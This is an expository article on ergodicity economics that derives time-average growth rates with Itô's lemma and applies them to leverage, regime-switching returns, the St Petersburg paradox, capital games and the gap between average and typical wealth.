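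### Itô's lemma

As the steps shrink to nothing, the rule for one step becomes a stochastic differential equation:

dW = mu·W dt + sigma·W dB.

Here dt is a very short time, and dB is the change in a Brownian motion B over that time. This change is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, and is independent of everything before it. Both terms of the equation are proportional to W, so the dynamics are multiplicative.

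The growth rate of a run depends on the change in ln W. In ordinary calculus, that change would be dW/W, which averages mu·dt, and the two growth rates would be the same. Ordinary calculus ignores squares of small changes because the square of dt is negligible next to dt. But dB is typically about √dt in size, so its square is about as large as dt, and over a time T these squares add up to T.

Itô's lemma, which the Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô published in the 1940s, is the chain rule of calculus with this extra term. For a smooth function f of W, with first derivative f′ and second derivative f″,

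df = (mu·W f′ + ½ sigma²W² f″) dt + sigma·W f′ dB.

The new piece is the one with f″, which measures the curvature of f. For the logarithm, f′ = 1/W and f″ = −1/W², so W drops out:

d ln W = (mu − sigma²/2) dt + sigma dB.

This equation has constant coefficients, and adding up the changes from time 0 to T solves it:

W_T = W_0 exp((mu − sigma²/2)T + sigma·B_T).

The growth rate of the run is therefore mu − sigma²/2 + sigma·B_T/T. The random part has a standard deviation of sigma/√T, which vanishes as T grows, and the time-average growth rate is

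g = mu − sigma²/2.

Expected wealth behaves differently because the exponential function turns symmetric fluctuations in log wealth into larger gains than losses. The expected value of exp(sigma·B_T) is exp(sigma²T/2), which cancels the factor exp(-sigma²T/2) that comes from the curvature of the logarithm, so E[W_T] = W_0 exp(mu·T).

In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, Peters (2009) obtains both rates from a single formula, which gives the growth rate of the average wealth of N independent runs at time T. This rate is mu if N goes to infinity while T stays fixed, and mu − sigma²/2 if N = 1 and T goes to infinity. The result therefore depends on the order of the two limits, which Peters interprets as the model's non-ergodicity.

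In *Leverage efficiency*, Peters and Adamou (2011) trace the gap between arithmetic and geometric means in a repeated gamble to an 1870 book by William Whitworth, and the correction −sigma²/2 to Itô's 1944 work.

### What the two rates look like over time

With 5% drift and 20% volatility, nearly every run eventually grows, unlike in the all-in coin game, but the mean still grows faster than the typical result.

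| Years | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead | Chance of beating the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 68% | 38% |
| 30 | 4.48 | 2.46 | 79% | 29% |
| 100 | 148 | 20 | 93% | 16% |

Peters calculates how long a run takes to show its trend. This happens when the trend equals the typical deviation, at T = sigma²/g², which is 44 years in this example. Peters calls the activity gambling before that point and investing after it.

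Peters's simulation uses a drift of 5% and a volatility of 45% per time unit, which match the mean and standard deviation of the coin's return when the player stakes everything. The formula gives a growth rate of −0.051, close to the coin's exact −0.0527, even though wealth moves continuously in the model and makes one large jump per round in the coin game.

### Leverage

Leverage, written l, is the stake f of the coin game without the upper limit of 1. An investor at l = 2 has borrowed as much again as they own. Leverage multiplies both the drift and the volatility by l. Since the growth rate subtracts half the square of the volatility, the penalty grows with l². If borrowing is free and cash earns nothing, the example becomes

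g(l) = 0.05 l − 0.02 l².

| Leverage | Growth rate of expected wealth | Volatility | Time-average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| 1.25 | 6.25% | 25% | 3.125% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | −12% |

Growth peaks at l = 1.25 and falls to zero at l = 2.5. The curve is flat near the peak, so raising l from 1 to 1.25 adds only an eighth of a percentage point of growth but increases volatility by a quarter.

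When borrowing and cash both carry an interest rate r, Peters finds that the best leverage is

l* = (mu − r)/sigma².

At an interest rate of 3%, cash and the risky asset in this example both grow at 3% over the long run. The formula gives l* = 0.5, and the wealth of an investor who keeps half in each grows at 3.5%. The mixture has a drift of 4% and a volatility of 10%, so fluctuations reduce its growth rate by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2 percentage points for the risky asset alone.

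The economist Robert Merton had reached this ratio much earlier, and by a different route. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, studied a person who invests and spends over a lifetime so as to maximise expected utility, the expected value of a function that says how much each outcome is worth to the chooser. For a common family of such functions, the best share to hold in the risky asset is

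(mu − r)/(A·sigma²),

where A, the person's relative risk aversion, measures how strongly they dislike proportional losses. The share stays the same at every age and level of wealth. The logarithm is the member of the family with A = 1, and its share equals the growth-optimal leverage.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023), an economist's sharp attack on the approach, derives both answers from the same equation for wealth. Expected utility of wealth at a fixed date is highest where r + (mu − r)l − A·sigma²l²/2 is highest, and the growth rate is this expression with A = 1. In the example with free borrowing, a person with A = 2 would choose a leverage of 0.625, half the growth-optimal level, and their wealth would grow at 2.34% a year. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether A is a matter of taste.

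### A process that moves between states

So far mu and sigma have been fixed. In most repeated decisions, they depend on the situation, and the situation depends partly on what the decision-maker does. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, consider a decision process with finitely many states, in which the return (their word is cumulative reward) follows geometric Brownian motion with its own drift mu_i and volatility sigma_i in each state i. Once the policy is fixed, the process moves between states at random. They assume that it can get from any state to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle, so that the share of time it spends in state i settles at a long-run value d_i. Then

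g = sum over i of d_i (mu_i − sigma_i²/2).

The proof splits one run of long duration T at every change of state. By Itô's lemma, the log growth over a stretch of length t_k is (mu_k − sigma_k²/2)t_k plus a random term sigma_k·B(t_k). Log growth adds across stretches, so the total over T is the sum of the steady terms plus the sum of the random terms.

The steady terms, grouped by state, add up to T times the sum over i of (share of time in state i) × (mu_i − sigma_i²/2), and the shares approach d_i as T grows. The variance of the random terms' sum is the sum of sigma_k²t_k, which is at most T times the largest sigma². Dividing all the terms by T to get a growth rate divides this variance by T², so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. The growth rate therefore approaches the sum over i of d_i × (mu_i − sigma_i²/2).

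Sheng and Baumann substitute the limiting shares d_i into the steady part for any large T. The substitution is exact only in the limit, but their result is still correct. Shao (2016) had already proved a stronger, continuous-time version in *Ergodicity and first passage probability of regime-switching geometric Brownian motions*: the growth rate converges to the weighted sum in almost every run, and wealth goes to infinity if the sum is positive and to zero if it is negative.

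Suppose a calm state has drift 0.10 and volatility 0.2, a turbulent state has drift 0.05 and volatility 0.5, and the process spends 60% of its time in the calm one. The growth rates within the states are 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 and 0.05 − 0.125 = −0.075. The run grows at

g = 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × (−0.075) = 0.018.

A policy that raised the calm share to 80% would raise g to 0.049. The average drift would rise much less, from 0.08 to 0.09. The two criteria can also conflict. If the turbulent state had a drift of 0.15, each turbulent year would raise expected wealth more than a calm year, but a single run would grow at only 0.025 in the turbulent state.

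Shao proves that the long-run growth rate of expected wealth is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the drifts with the rates of switching between states. This generally differs from the average drift. In the two-state example, if calm spells last 5 years on average and turbulent ones 3⅓ years, expected wealth grows at 8.1% a year. If both kinds of spell last ten times as long, the shares of time are unchanged, but the rate rises to 8.9%, because runs that happen to stay in the high-drift state for a long time compound there and weigh heavily in the mean. The growth rate of a single run is 1.8% in both cases, because it depends only on the shares.

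Sheng and Baumann then make a slip in their equation (7), which sets the geometric mean of the ratio of wealth from one time unit to the next equal to g. Since g is a logarithmic rate, the ratio should be e^g. With g = 0.018, wealth grows by a factor of 1.018 per time unit, but the equation as printed would leave the agent with 1.8% of its wealth after each one. The ratio also equals e^g only as an average over a long stretch, because wealth in a single run keeps jumping from one step to the next. The slip doesn't change which policy is best, because e^g rises with g. It would matter wherever one adds the growth rate to another quantity, as their learning algorithm does.

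The formula also requires states that settle into a stable distribution, because it uses their long-run shares d_i. Baumann and colleagues point out that treating wealth itself as a state makes the coin game fit the usual framework, but wealth never settles into such a distribution.

### When the changes are not small

The continuous model makes every change tiny. For bets with large swings, a related approximation uses only the mean and variance of the growth factor X:

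g ≈ ln(mean) − variance/(2·mean²).

*Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024), a population biology study, derives the approximation by writing X as its mean times (1 + Y), where Y is the relative deviation from the mean. Then g = ln(mean) + E[ln(1 + Y)], and ln(1 + Y) = Y − Y²/2 + Y³/3 − Y⁴/4 + ⋯. The average of Y is zero and the average of Y² is variance/mean², so dropping the terms after Y² gives g ≈ ln(mean) − variance/(2 × mean²).

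In the coin game, the mean is 1.05 and the variance is 0.2025, which gives 0.0488 − 0.0918 = −0.043. The exact figure is −0.053, so the approximation understates the loss by almost a fifth. The cubic term is zero because the two outcomes are equally far from the mean. The fourth-power term subtracts 0.0084, which brings the estimate to −0.051.

An error of this size can change the sign of the estimated growth rate. Suppose a coin flip raises wealth by 37.5% on heads and lowers it by 27.5% on tails. The mean growth factor is 1.05 and the approximate growth rate is +0.0009, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.375 × 0.725 = 0.997, so the true rate is −0.0016. For a coin flip that raises wealth by 15% or lowers it by 5%, the approximation is right to four decimal places.

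Of the dropped terms, the cubic term raises the growth rate when the distribution has a long upper tail, and the fourth-power term lowers it when there are extreme outcomes on either side. Young and Trent (1969) worked out this relationship in *Geometric Mean Approximations of Individual Security and Portfolio Performance* and tested several approximations on monthly and annual returns of shares and portfolios.

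No formula based on the mean and variance alone can handle a possible total loss. Latané's red ticket, which multiplies wealth by 2.5 or by 0, has an approximate growth rate of 0.223 − 0.5 = −0.277, but its true growth rate is minus infinity. *Variance and the Inequality of Arithmetic and Geometric Means* (2014) shows that for n equally likely positive factors, the geometric mean is at most √(n − 1) standard deviations below the arithmetic mean. For the coin, the gap is 0.10 and the limit is 0.45. The gap approaches the limit when one factor is close to zero, which is nearly a total loss, and the others are equal.

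### Where the model breaks down

In an updated version of their paper, Peters and Adamou tested the leverage formula on daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from August 1955 to March 2017. They computed what an investor would have earned by holding each leverage constant through daily rebalancing. Over a wide middle range of leverages, the growth rate closely followed the parabola for a safe interest rate of 4.9%, an excess drift of 2.9% and a volatility of 15.7%. The best leverage was 1.17, though their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 for an estimate from 62 years of data.

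The parabola fails at extreme leverage. At a leverage of 4.89, it gives a loss of about 10% a year, but an actual investor would have lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell 20.47%. With a volatility of 15.7%, a typical daily move is about 1%, so a fall that large is more than 20 standard deviations and would effectively never happen in the model. Investors who had shorted the index at more than 8.64 times their wealth would have gone broke on 13 October 2008, when it rose 11.58%.

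Geometric Brownian motion has no jumps, so an investor can always adjust the holding before a loss becomes total. Wealth in the model can therefore get very small but never reach zero, whatever the leverage. Peters remarks that the idea of a time-average growth rate still applies when returns don't follow the model, since one can compute the geometric mean of whatever distribution they do follow. But that requires knowing how often the worst outcomes occur.

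Keeping leverage constant also costs money. An investor with $100 at a leverage of 1.25 holds $125 of shares. If prices rise 10%, the shares are worth $137.50 and the investor's own wealth is $112.50, so they must buy another $3.13 of shares to get back to 1.25. If prices fall 10%, they must sell the same amount. The formula assumes that they do this continuously and for free. When Peters and Adamou included the higher interest rate that banks charge borrowers and a cost of 0.2% of the value of each trade, the best leverage fell from 1.17 to 1.00, which requires no trading.

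The logarithm also requires wealth to stay positive. A share portfolio without debt does, but the accumulated reward of a learning agent often doesn't, because many tasks give penalties as well as rewards. Sheng and Baumann note that the geometric mean involves taking roots, which don't work for negative numbers. The ratio of two negative returns can still be computed, but it can mislead. If the return falls from −10 to −20, the ratio is 2, the same as for a rise from 10 to 20.

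Finally, the drift may depend on wealth itself. A large enough fund moves prices against itself when it trades, and a growing population runs short of food. *Optimal growth trajectories with finite carrying capacity* (2015) studies the best leverage when the drift falls as the amount invested increases. For example, if the 5% drift falls linearly to zero as the amount invested approaches some capacity, and the volatility stays at 20%, the leverage that maximises the growth of log wealth at a given moment is 1.25 for a tiny fund and 0.56 for one whose own wealth is half the capacity. The state-weighted formula doesn't work here, because the relevant state is wealth, and as long as wealth keeps growing, the process never returns to earlier states.

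## How ergodicity economics frames the choice

In the coin game and in geometric Brownian motion, wealth isn't ergodic, but the changes in its logarithm are. Ergodicity economics generalizes this into a method for decisions under risk. The decision-maker works out how wealth changes over time, finds the function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and picks the option that makes this function grow fastest.

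Peters started the programme with two papers published in journals in 2011, one on leverage and one on an 18th-century gambling puzzle. According to the London Mathematical Laboratory's website, Peters invented the coin game that year for a 15-minute public talk in London. In June 2025 Peters and Adamou published *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, which the Santa Fe Institute describes as the first textbook in the field.

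### When an expected value matters to one person

Expected value began as a way to divide money fairly. In 1654 Pascal and Fermat worked out how gamblers should split the pot if they abandon a game before it ends, giving each player the average of what that player would win over all the ways the game could have finished. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, points out that this was a moral rule rather than a prediction, although people soon used the same average to predict how gambles would turn out.

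Peters thinks an expected value matters to one person in only two situations. In the first, the person belongs to a large group whose members take independent risks and share the proceeds, so each member receives the average. In the second, the quantity is ergodic, so its average over possible outcomes equals its average over a long time in one life.

Physicists rely on these averages being equal when they calculate the pressure of a gas. Pressure is a time average of molecules' impacts on a wall, but nobody can track the molecules, so Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell replaced the time average with an average over all the states the gas might be in. This works because the large-scale properties of a gas in equilibrium don't change. Wealth usually grows or shrinks, so Peters sees no reason to expect its time and ensemble averages to be equal.

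Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, claims that for 350 years economic theory has replaced time averages with expected values without checking that the two are equal. On this view, a person who maximises an expected value acts as if they could share resources with copies of themselves in parallel universes. Many economists reply that expected utility theory is based on axioms about preferences and assumes nothing about averages over time.

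### From wealth to a growth rate

Even when payments are certain, choosing between them means comparing growth rates. Peters gives the example of two otherwise identical jobs, one paying $12,000 a year and the other $2,000 a month. The monthly payment is smaller, but it makes wealth grow faster. For savings accounts paying 4% a year and 1% a month, the right comparison is the change in the logarithm of wealth per year, which is 0.039 for the first and 0.119 for the second. In both examples the useful measure is the one that stays constant while wealth grows, which is dollars per year for a salary and the change in the logarithm per year for interest.

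When outcomes are random, growth rates vary, so comparing two options requires a criterion. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou prefer one option to another if the probability that it leaves the person richer than the other would approaches 1 over time. Comparing dollars gained per year often can't determine which option meets this criterion. For two investments that follow geometric Brownian motion with positive growth, dollars gained per year increase without limit, so there are no finite values to compare.

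Ergodicity economics compares options using an increasing function u of wealth, so more wealth always means more u. If the changes in u over equal periods are independent and have the same distribution, u is called the ergodicity transformation. By the law of large numbers, the average change in u along a single run then approaches the expected change, so the option with the highest expected change in u per unit of time also yields the most wealth in the long run.

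### Deriving the transformation

Suppose wealth follows

dW = a(W) dt + b(W) dB,

where a(W) is the drift at wealth W, b(W) is the size of the fluctuations, and B is a Brownian motion as before. If u has independent, identically distributed changes and never jumps, it must be a Brownian motion with constant drift m and constant volatility s:

du = m dt + s dB.

Itô's lemma gives the changes in u in terms of a and b:

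du = (a u′ + ½ b² u″) dt + b u′ dB.

The two expressions for du agree only if

b u′ = s and a u′ + ½ b² u″ = m.

The equation on the left gives u′ = s/b, so the slope of u is proportional to 1/b. The transformation is steep where fluctuations are small and shallow where they are large, so that a typical fluctuation moves u by the same amount at every level of wealth. Differentiating once more gives u″ = −s b′/b². Putting both derivatives into the equation on the right gives a s/b − s b′/2 = m, or

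a = b (m/s + b′/2).

The size of the fluctuations alone therefore determines the shape of u. A transformation exists only if the drift satisfies this condition for some constant m/s.

Under additive dynamics b is constant, so u is a straight line and the condition requires a constant drift. For geometric Brownian motion b = sigma·W, so u′ is proportional to 1/W and u is logarithmic. The condition then requires a drift proportional to W, which mu·W satisfies. Setting s = sigma reduces the condition to mu = m + sigma²/2, so m = mu − sigma²/2, which is the time-average growth rate from Itô's lemma.

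Between these cases lie dynamics whose fluctuations grow with wealth, but less than in proportion to it. If b = 2s√W, then u′ = 1/(2√W) and u = √W. Since b′ = s/√W, the condition gives

a = 2s√W (m/s + s/(2√W)) = 2m√W + s².

Because √W is a Brownian motion with drift, wealth grows roughly as the square of time. With m = 0.5 and s = 1 a year, someone who starts with $100 has √W = 10. After 100 years, √W is typically about 60 and wealth about $3,600. In the long run, the yearly gain in dollars increases without limit and the growth rate of log wealth falls to zero, so of the three, only √W grows at a rate that converges to a positive number, m.

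A single coin toss can fit any of the three dynamics. Suppose a player with $100 gains $50 on heads and loses $40 on tails. The dynamics differ in how much the player gains or loses on the same toss once they have a different amount of money.

| Dynamics | Transformation u | Heads or tails at $100 | Heads or tails at $400 | Average change in u per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | W | +$50, −$40 | +$50, −$40 | +5 |
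| Square root | √W | +$50, −$40 | +$95, −$85 | −0.003 |
| Multiplicative | ln W | +$50, −$40 | +$200, −$160 | −0.053 |

A person who maximises long-run growth accepts the additive game, narrowly declines the square-root game, and firmly declines the multiplicative game. The square-root game also needs a special rule when wealth is below about $5.08, because tails would then take √W below zero. √W can't go below zero in the continuous version either, although with m = 0.5 and s = 1 only about one run in 22,000 that starts at $100 ever reaches zero. Peters and Adamou handle such limits by keeping only the runs that never cross them.

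### Circumstances in place of taste

A person who follows Peters and Adamou does the same calculation as an expected-utility maximiser, but with the ergodicity transformation in place of the utility function. If the two functions differ at most by a constant factor and an added constant, the two people always make the same choices. Economists normally attribute the curvature of a utility function to a person's tastes, whereas in ergodicity economics it comes from how that person's wealth changes.

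A person's apparent taste for risk may reflect the dynamics they face, with additive dynamics making them seem bold and multiplicative dynamics making them seem cautious. Peters adds that, for a rich person, the logarithm of wealth is nearly linear over the range of a given dollar bet, so the rich seem bolder than the poor even if everyone maximises growth. If this account is right, changing the dynamics should change a person's apparent taste for risk, and researchers have tested this prediction in laboratory experiments.

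Peters and Adamou also start from a utility function and derive the dynamics for which it is growth-optimal. One of their examples is u = e^W, an upward-curving function that economists would call risk-seeking. It is growth-optimal when fluctuations shrink with wealth as e^(−W). The poor then face large swings and the rich very small ones, so a poor person does well to gamble, because wealth is hard to lose once gained.

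For the family of utility functions in Merton's portfolio problem, with relative risk aversion A, the matching fluctuations are proportional to W^A. The additive case is A = 0, the square root is A = ½ and the logarithm is A = 1. If A is above 1 and u has positive drift, wealth becomes infinite in finite time. With A = 2, for example, u = 1 − 1/W, which is below 1 at any finite wealth, but a Brownian motion with positive drift always reaches 1 eventually. Starting from W = 1, with m = 0.05 and s = 0.2, this takes 20 years on average. Real fortunes don't become infinite, so growth-optimality under some dynamics can't fully explain the choices of a person who has A = 2 at every level of wealth. Peters accepts that people can have good reasons to take less risk than the growth-optimal amount, for example if they need part of their wealth for something vital.

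In a May 2025 post, *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, Peters and Hulme make the stronger claim that expected-utility maximisers end up with less utility in the long run unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. They reason that the growth-optimal investor almost surely ends up richer, and more wealth always means more utility. In their example, which has the same drift and volatility as the leverage table above, an expected-utility maximiser chooses Merton's leverage, 1.25/A. They warn that any leverage outside the "small range" between 0 and 2.5 destroys wealth.

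That range includes every investor with A above ½, so the warning applies only to people with little aversion to risk. The shortfall in utility can also be negligible. An investor with A = 2 gets richer more slowly than the growth-optimal investor, but under the utility function 1 − 1/W, both investors' utility approaches 1.

### Bernoulli, Laplace and the St Petersburg game

The logarithm entered economics through a gambling puzzle. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a lottery in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The lottery pays $1 if heads comes on the first toss, and the payout doubles with each additional toss. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite. But few people would pay more than $10 for a ticket. The puzzle is called the St Petersburg paradox, after the city whose academy published the most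 famous answer.

In 1738 Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that people care about the usefulness of money. If the usefulness of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth W, then du = dW/W, and the usefulness u is the logarithm of W. Gabriel Cramer had suggested the square root ten years earlier, and Bernoulli thought the two theories remarkably similar.

Peters gets the same formula without utility. A player with wealth W pays c for a ticket. Over many rounds, the share of rounds in which heads first comes on toss n approaches 1/2^n. The growth rate of a single run therefore approaches

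g = sum over n of (1/2^n) ln((W − c + 2^(n−1))/W).

This is the expected change in logarithmic utility, and it is finite. A ticket is worth buying if g is positive.

| Wealth | Highest price at which wealth still grows |
|---|---|
| $100 | $4.36 |
| $1,000 | $5.97 |
| $1 million | $10.94 |

These prices assume that the player repeatedly faces the same lottery, with the ticket price and payouts scaled to their wealth. In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) acknowledges that this is an extra assumption, and that under other dynamics a different function would replace the logarithm. If the dollar payouts stayed the same and the player had unlimited credit, the dynamics would be additive, and the player would eventually come out ahead at any ticket price. At $10 a ticket, this would take roughly a million rounds.

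In 2010 Peters argued that only logarithmic utility matches growth over time, and he took Bernoulli's approval of Cramer's square-root utility as evidence that Bernoulli hadn't seen the time argument. Later work by Peters and Adamou identified wealth dynamics that correspond to the square root.

Bernoulli also made a mistake about the ticket price, which Peters traces line by line in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*. Bernoulli compared the expected gain in utility if the ticket were free with the utility lost by paying for the ticket and winning nothing. Because the logarithm is curved, the difference between the two is not the expected change in utility from buying the ticket. For the St Petersburg game the error is small, lowering the most a player with $100 should pay from $4.36 to $4.20. For a certain prize the result is absurd, because under Bernoulli's rule a person with $100 should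 pay at most $50 for a guaranteed $100.

In his treatise on probability, Pierre-Simon Laplace presented Bernoulli's theory but calculated the expected net change in the logarithm of wealth, including the ticket price, without mentioning that he had changed the calculation. Later textbooks followed Laplace. Peters and Gell-Mann call the result Laplace's criterion and note that it is the time-average growth rate for multiplicative dynamics, though Laplace did not know this.

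In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger revisited Bernoulli's version and concluded that a utility function must have an upper limit, which would rule out the logarithm. He imagined a lottery that pays e^(2^n) − 1 times the player's wealth if heads first comes on toss n. The expected gain in logarithmic utility is infinite, which Menger took to mean that the player should accept any price. Peters replies that the smallest prize is 6.39 times the player's wealth, so nobody can lose at a price below that, and that logarithmic utility rules out any price above 7.39 times wealth, because heads on the first toss would then bankrupt the player. A highest price therefore exists, but the growth rate is infinite at every price below it. Menger's objection still holds in part, because the criterion can't rank a cheap ticket above an expensive one.

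### A narrower meaning of "ergodic"

In mathematics, "ergodic" describes a whole system together with a probability distribution that the system's motion leaves unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that the motion maps onto itself has probability 0 or 1, so the system doesn't split into regions that a run can never leave. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that in such a system, the time average of any quantity with a finite expected value equals that expected value.

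Peters and Adamou use "ergodic" only to mean that a quantity's time average equals its ensemble average. A quantity can meet this condition even if the system isn't ergodic in the mathematical sense. Suppose a person picks one of two fair coins, gold or silver, at random and then tosses it forever. The system isn't ergodic, because a run that starts with the gold coin never reaches the silver one. But the share of heads approaches the ensemble average of one half in every run, so a score of 1 for heads and 0 for tails is an ergodic observable.

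*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) states the mathematicians' definition of ergodicity and then offers Peters's coin game as a non-ergodic example. The definition doesn't strictly apply to wealth in that game, because no distribution of positive wealth stays the same from round to round. The tosses themselves are ergodic by that definition.

### Where the method gives no answer

Many ordinary situations have no ergodicity transformation. Suppose a person invests all their savings in shares and also adds k dollars a year from a wage, so that

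dW = (k + mu·W) dt + sigma·W dB.

The fluctuations are proportional to W, so the condition requires the drift to be proportional to W too, but with the wage it isn't. If the shares have positive time-average growth, the wage eventually becomes negligible compared with their value, and the logarithm still ranks portfolios correctly in the long run. If they don't, wealth settles into a stable distribution and has no long-run growth to maximise.

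A related problem arises when the options have different dynamics, because no single transformation suits both. The underlying criterion can still rank them by which option almost certainly leaves the person richer in the long run, but that can take a very long time. For example, someone might choose between $1,000 in a fund with a time-average growth rate of 3% a year and a salary of $50,000 a year that they save in cash. The criterion favors the fund, but in a typical run the fund takes about 323 years to overtake the saved salary.

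Time-average growth also stops matching expected utility when the date of a payment is uncertain. Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, study lotteries that pay a fixed amount at a random time. Someone who repeatedly receives $100 after either one year or three years, with equal chances, earns $100 every two years on average, or $50 a year. The expected value of the yearly rate is higher, at (100 + 33.3)/2 = $66.7. To make the two agree, a utility function would have to count the $100 as $75. If the possible dates were one year and nine years, it would have to count the same $100 as $36. Because this number depends on the dates, the time average isn't the expected value of any utility function of wealth alone.

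Time-average growth is harder to apply to one-off choices. Peters and Gell-Mann think the "one-shot" gamble of economics textbooks makes little sense, because every gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. For example, someone who loses their house can't bet it again. The only true one-shot gamble they can think of is a coin toss after which the player dies, and they say their method isn't meant for that case.

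The method needs similar choices to keep coming up, and it isn't enough that life goes on after a single choice. Suppose someone plays the multiplicative coin game only once. The toss permanently changes the logarithm of their wealth by either 0.405 or −0.511, but that change divided by the time T goes to zero as T grows. Their time-average growth rate is therefore the same whether they play or not. Peters argues that similar choices do keep coming up over a long enough time, and that one can group the rounds of a life by type and judge each type by its own growth rate.

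Finally, the decision-maker has to know the dynamics, and people rarely know a and b for their own wealth. Some learning agents instead estimate a transformation from past runs. Ergodicity economics replaces an unknown preference with dynamics that are observable in principle, but the choice of dynamics matters as much as the choice of utility function did.

### Games between players whose capital grows

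When people's choices affect one another, the same idea leads to a version of game theory. In *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, Abramowitz (2025) defines a capital game by its players, their possible actions, their starting capital, their final capital after each combination of actions, the time the game takes, and the dynamics each player faces. In a growth equilibrium, no player can increase their time-average growth rate by changing strategy alone. This adapts the Nash equilibrium, which applies the same condition to expected utility.

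Abramowitz proves that if every player's capital stays positive and every player's dynamics have a suitable transformation, replacing each payoff with the change in transformed capital gives a new game whose Nash equilibria are exactly the growth equilibria of the capital game. Under these conditions, at least one growth equilibrium therefore always exists. The players can face different dynamics. For example, a gambler who bets a fixed fraction of their money at roulette faces multiplicative dynamics, but the casino doesn't, because the bets aren't a fixed fraction of its money. The result requires players to know each other's dynamics, and Abramowitz leaves open what happens when they don't, or when no transformation exists.

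Whether a game is played can depend on the dynamics. Suppose Anna and Ben have $100 each, and each secretly chooses heads, tails or staying out. If they choose the same side, Anna ends up with $150 and Ben with $60. If they choose different sides, the amounts are reversed. If either stays out, both keep their $100. Under additive dynamics, it is an equilibrium for both to play and pick a side at random, since each then gains $5 on average. Under multiplicative dynamics, each round adds 0.405 to the logarithm of one player's capital and subtracts 0.511 from the other's. Because the total is negative, at least one of them would do better by staying out, so they do not play in any equilibrium.

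If no player randomises, the dynamics don't affect the choice, because an increasing function preserves the order of two certain amounts. Randomness also disappears if Anna and Ben agree beforehand to share the proceeds equally. One always gets $150 and the other $60, so each would receive $105 every time.

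## Large groups, pooled risks and the expected value

An expected value can describe what happens to real people in two ways. The first is an agreement to share, like Anna and Ben's. If players share their winnings after every round, each member's wealth can grow at nearly the rate of the expected value for as long as they play. The second is for many people to play the coin game separately. Their average wealth follows the expected value for a while, although most of them lose money, and this requires far more people than sharing does.

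### How many separate runs it takes

Suppose N players each stake everything on their own coin and share nothing. Sort the possible runs by q, the share of tosses that land heads. After T rounds, a run with share q has multiplied its wealth by exp(T·r(q)), where

r(q) = q ln 1.5 + (1 − q) ln 0.6.

For a fair coin, the probability of such a run falls roughly as exp(−T·D(q)), where

D(q) = q ln 2q + (1 − q) ln 2(1 − q)

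is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability q and a fair one. Runs with share q therefore add about exp(T(r − D)) to mean wealth, and for large T the share with the largest exponent outweighs all the others. The exponent peaks where q/(1 − q) = 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, which gives q = 5/7, or about 71% heads.

At that share, r is 0.1437 and D is 0.0949, and their difference, 0.0488, is the growth rate of expected wealth. The runs that account for most of the mean have a probability of about exp(−0.095T), so a group needs about exp(0.095T) members to have a fair chance of including one. That is about 13,000 players for 100 rounds and about 10⁴¹ for 1,000 rounds. The average wealth of N players follows the mean for about 10.5 × ln N rounds. If all eight billion people played, their average would follow it for about 240 rounds. It would keep rising, ever more slowly, for several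 hundred more rounds and then fall towards zero.

The figure of 13,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate. More often than not, a group of that size contains nobody with more than 69 heads, and runs with 69 heads or fewer contribute about a third of the expected value. Estimating the mean after 100 rounds with a standard error of 10% would take about two billion runs. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, repeated the simulation of 10,000 players who start with $100. The mean was $22,303, compared with the exact expected value of $13,150, and one player held 53% of the money.

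The physicist Sidney Redner argued in a 1990 tutorial on random multiplicative processes that the number of runs must grow exponentially with time for their average to approach the expected value. According to Peters and Klein, Redner reasoned that the probability of an unbroken series of gains falls exponentially. In the coin game, a group would need about 10³⁰ players to include one with 100 heads in a row. Its average can approach the expected value with far fewer players, because that streak adds almost nothing to the mean.

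The calculation above uses large deviation theory, the mathematics of how fast unusual averages become rare. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, apply the theory to whole populations and find that nearly all wealth ends up with people who had one particular kind of luck. In the coin game, these people tossed about 71% heads, and their share of the population shrinks by about 9% a round. The 2022 working-paper version adds that sampling dollars instead of people gives a distorted picture of the coin, because the owner of a randomly chosen dollar got heads on the last toss 71% of the time.

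*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) extends the argument from expected wealth to expected utility. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion A, runs with one particular share of heads again dominate the average over a long horizon. In the coin game that share is 71% for A = 0, which is expected wealth, 50% for the logarithm (A = 1) and 29% for A = 2. A cautious person (A above 1) who maximises expected utility over a long horizon therefore bases choices mainly on runs much unluckier than almost anyone's, and a bold one (A below 1) on runs much luckier.

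### The average of a finite group

Geometric Brownian motion has a similar limit. The log wealth of one run is (mu − sigma²/2)T + sigma·B_T, and the runs that carry the mean have B_T close to sigma·T. Since B_T has a standard deviation of √T, the probability of a value that high is about exp(−sigma²T/2). N separate runs therefore track the mean until roughly

T = 2 ln N / sigma².

With a volatility of 20% a year, the average wealth of ten separate investors tracks the expected value for about 115 years, and the average for a thousand does so for about 345. With a volatility of 45%, similar to the coin game's, these periods shorten to about 23 and 68 years.

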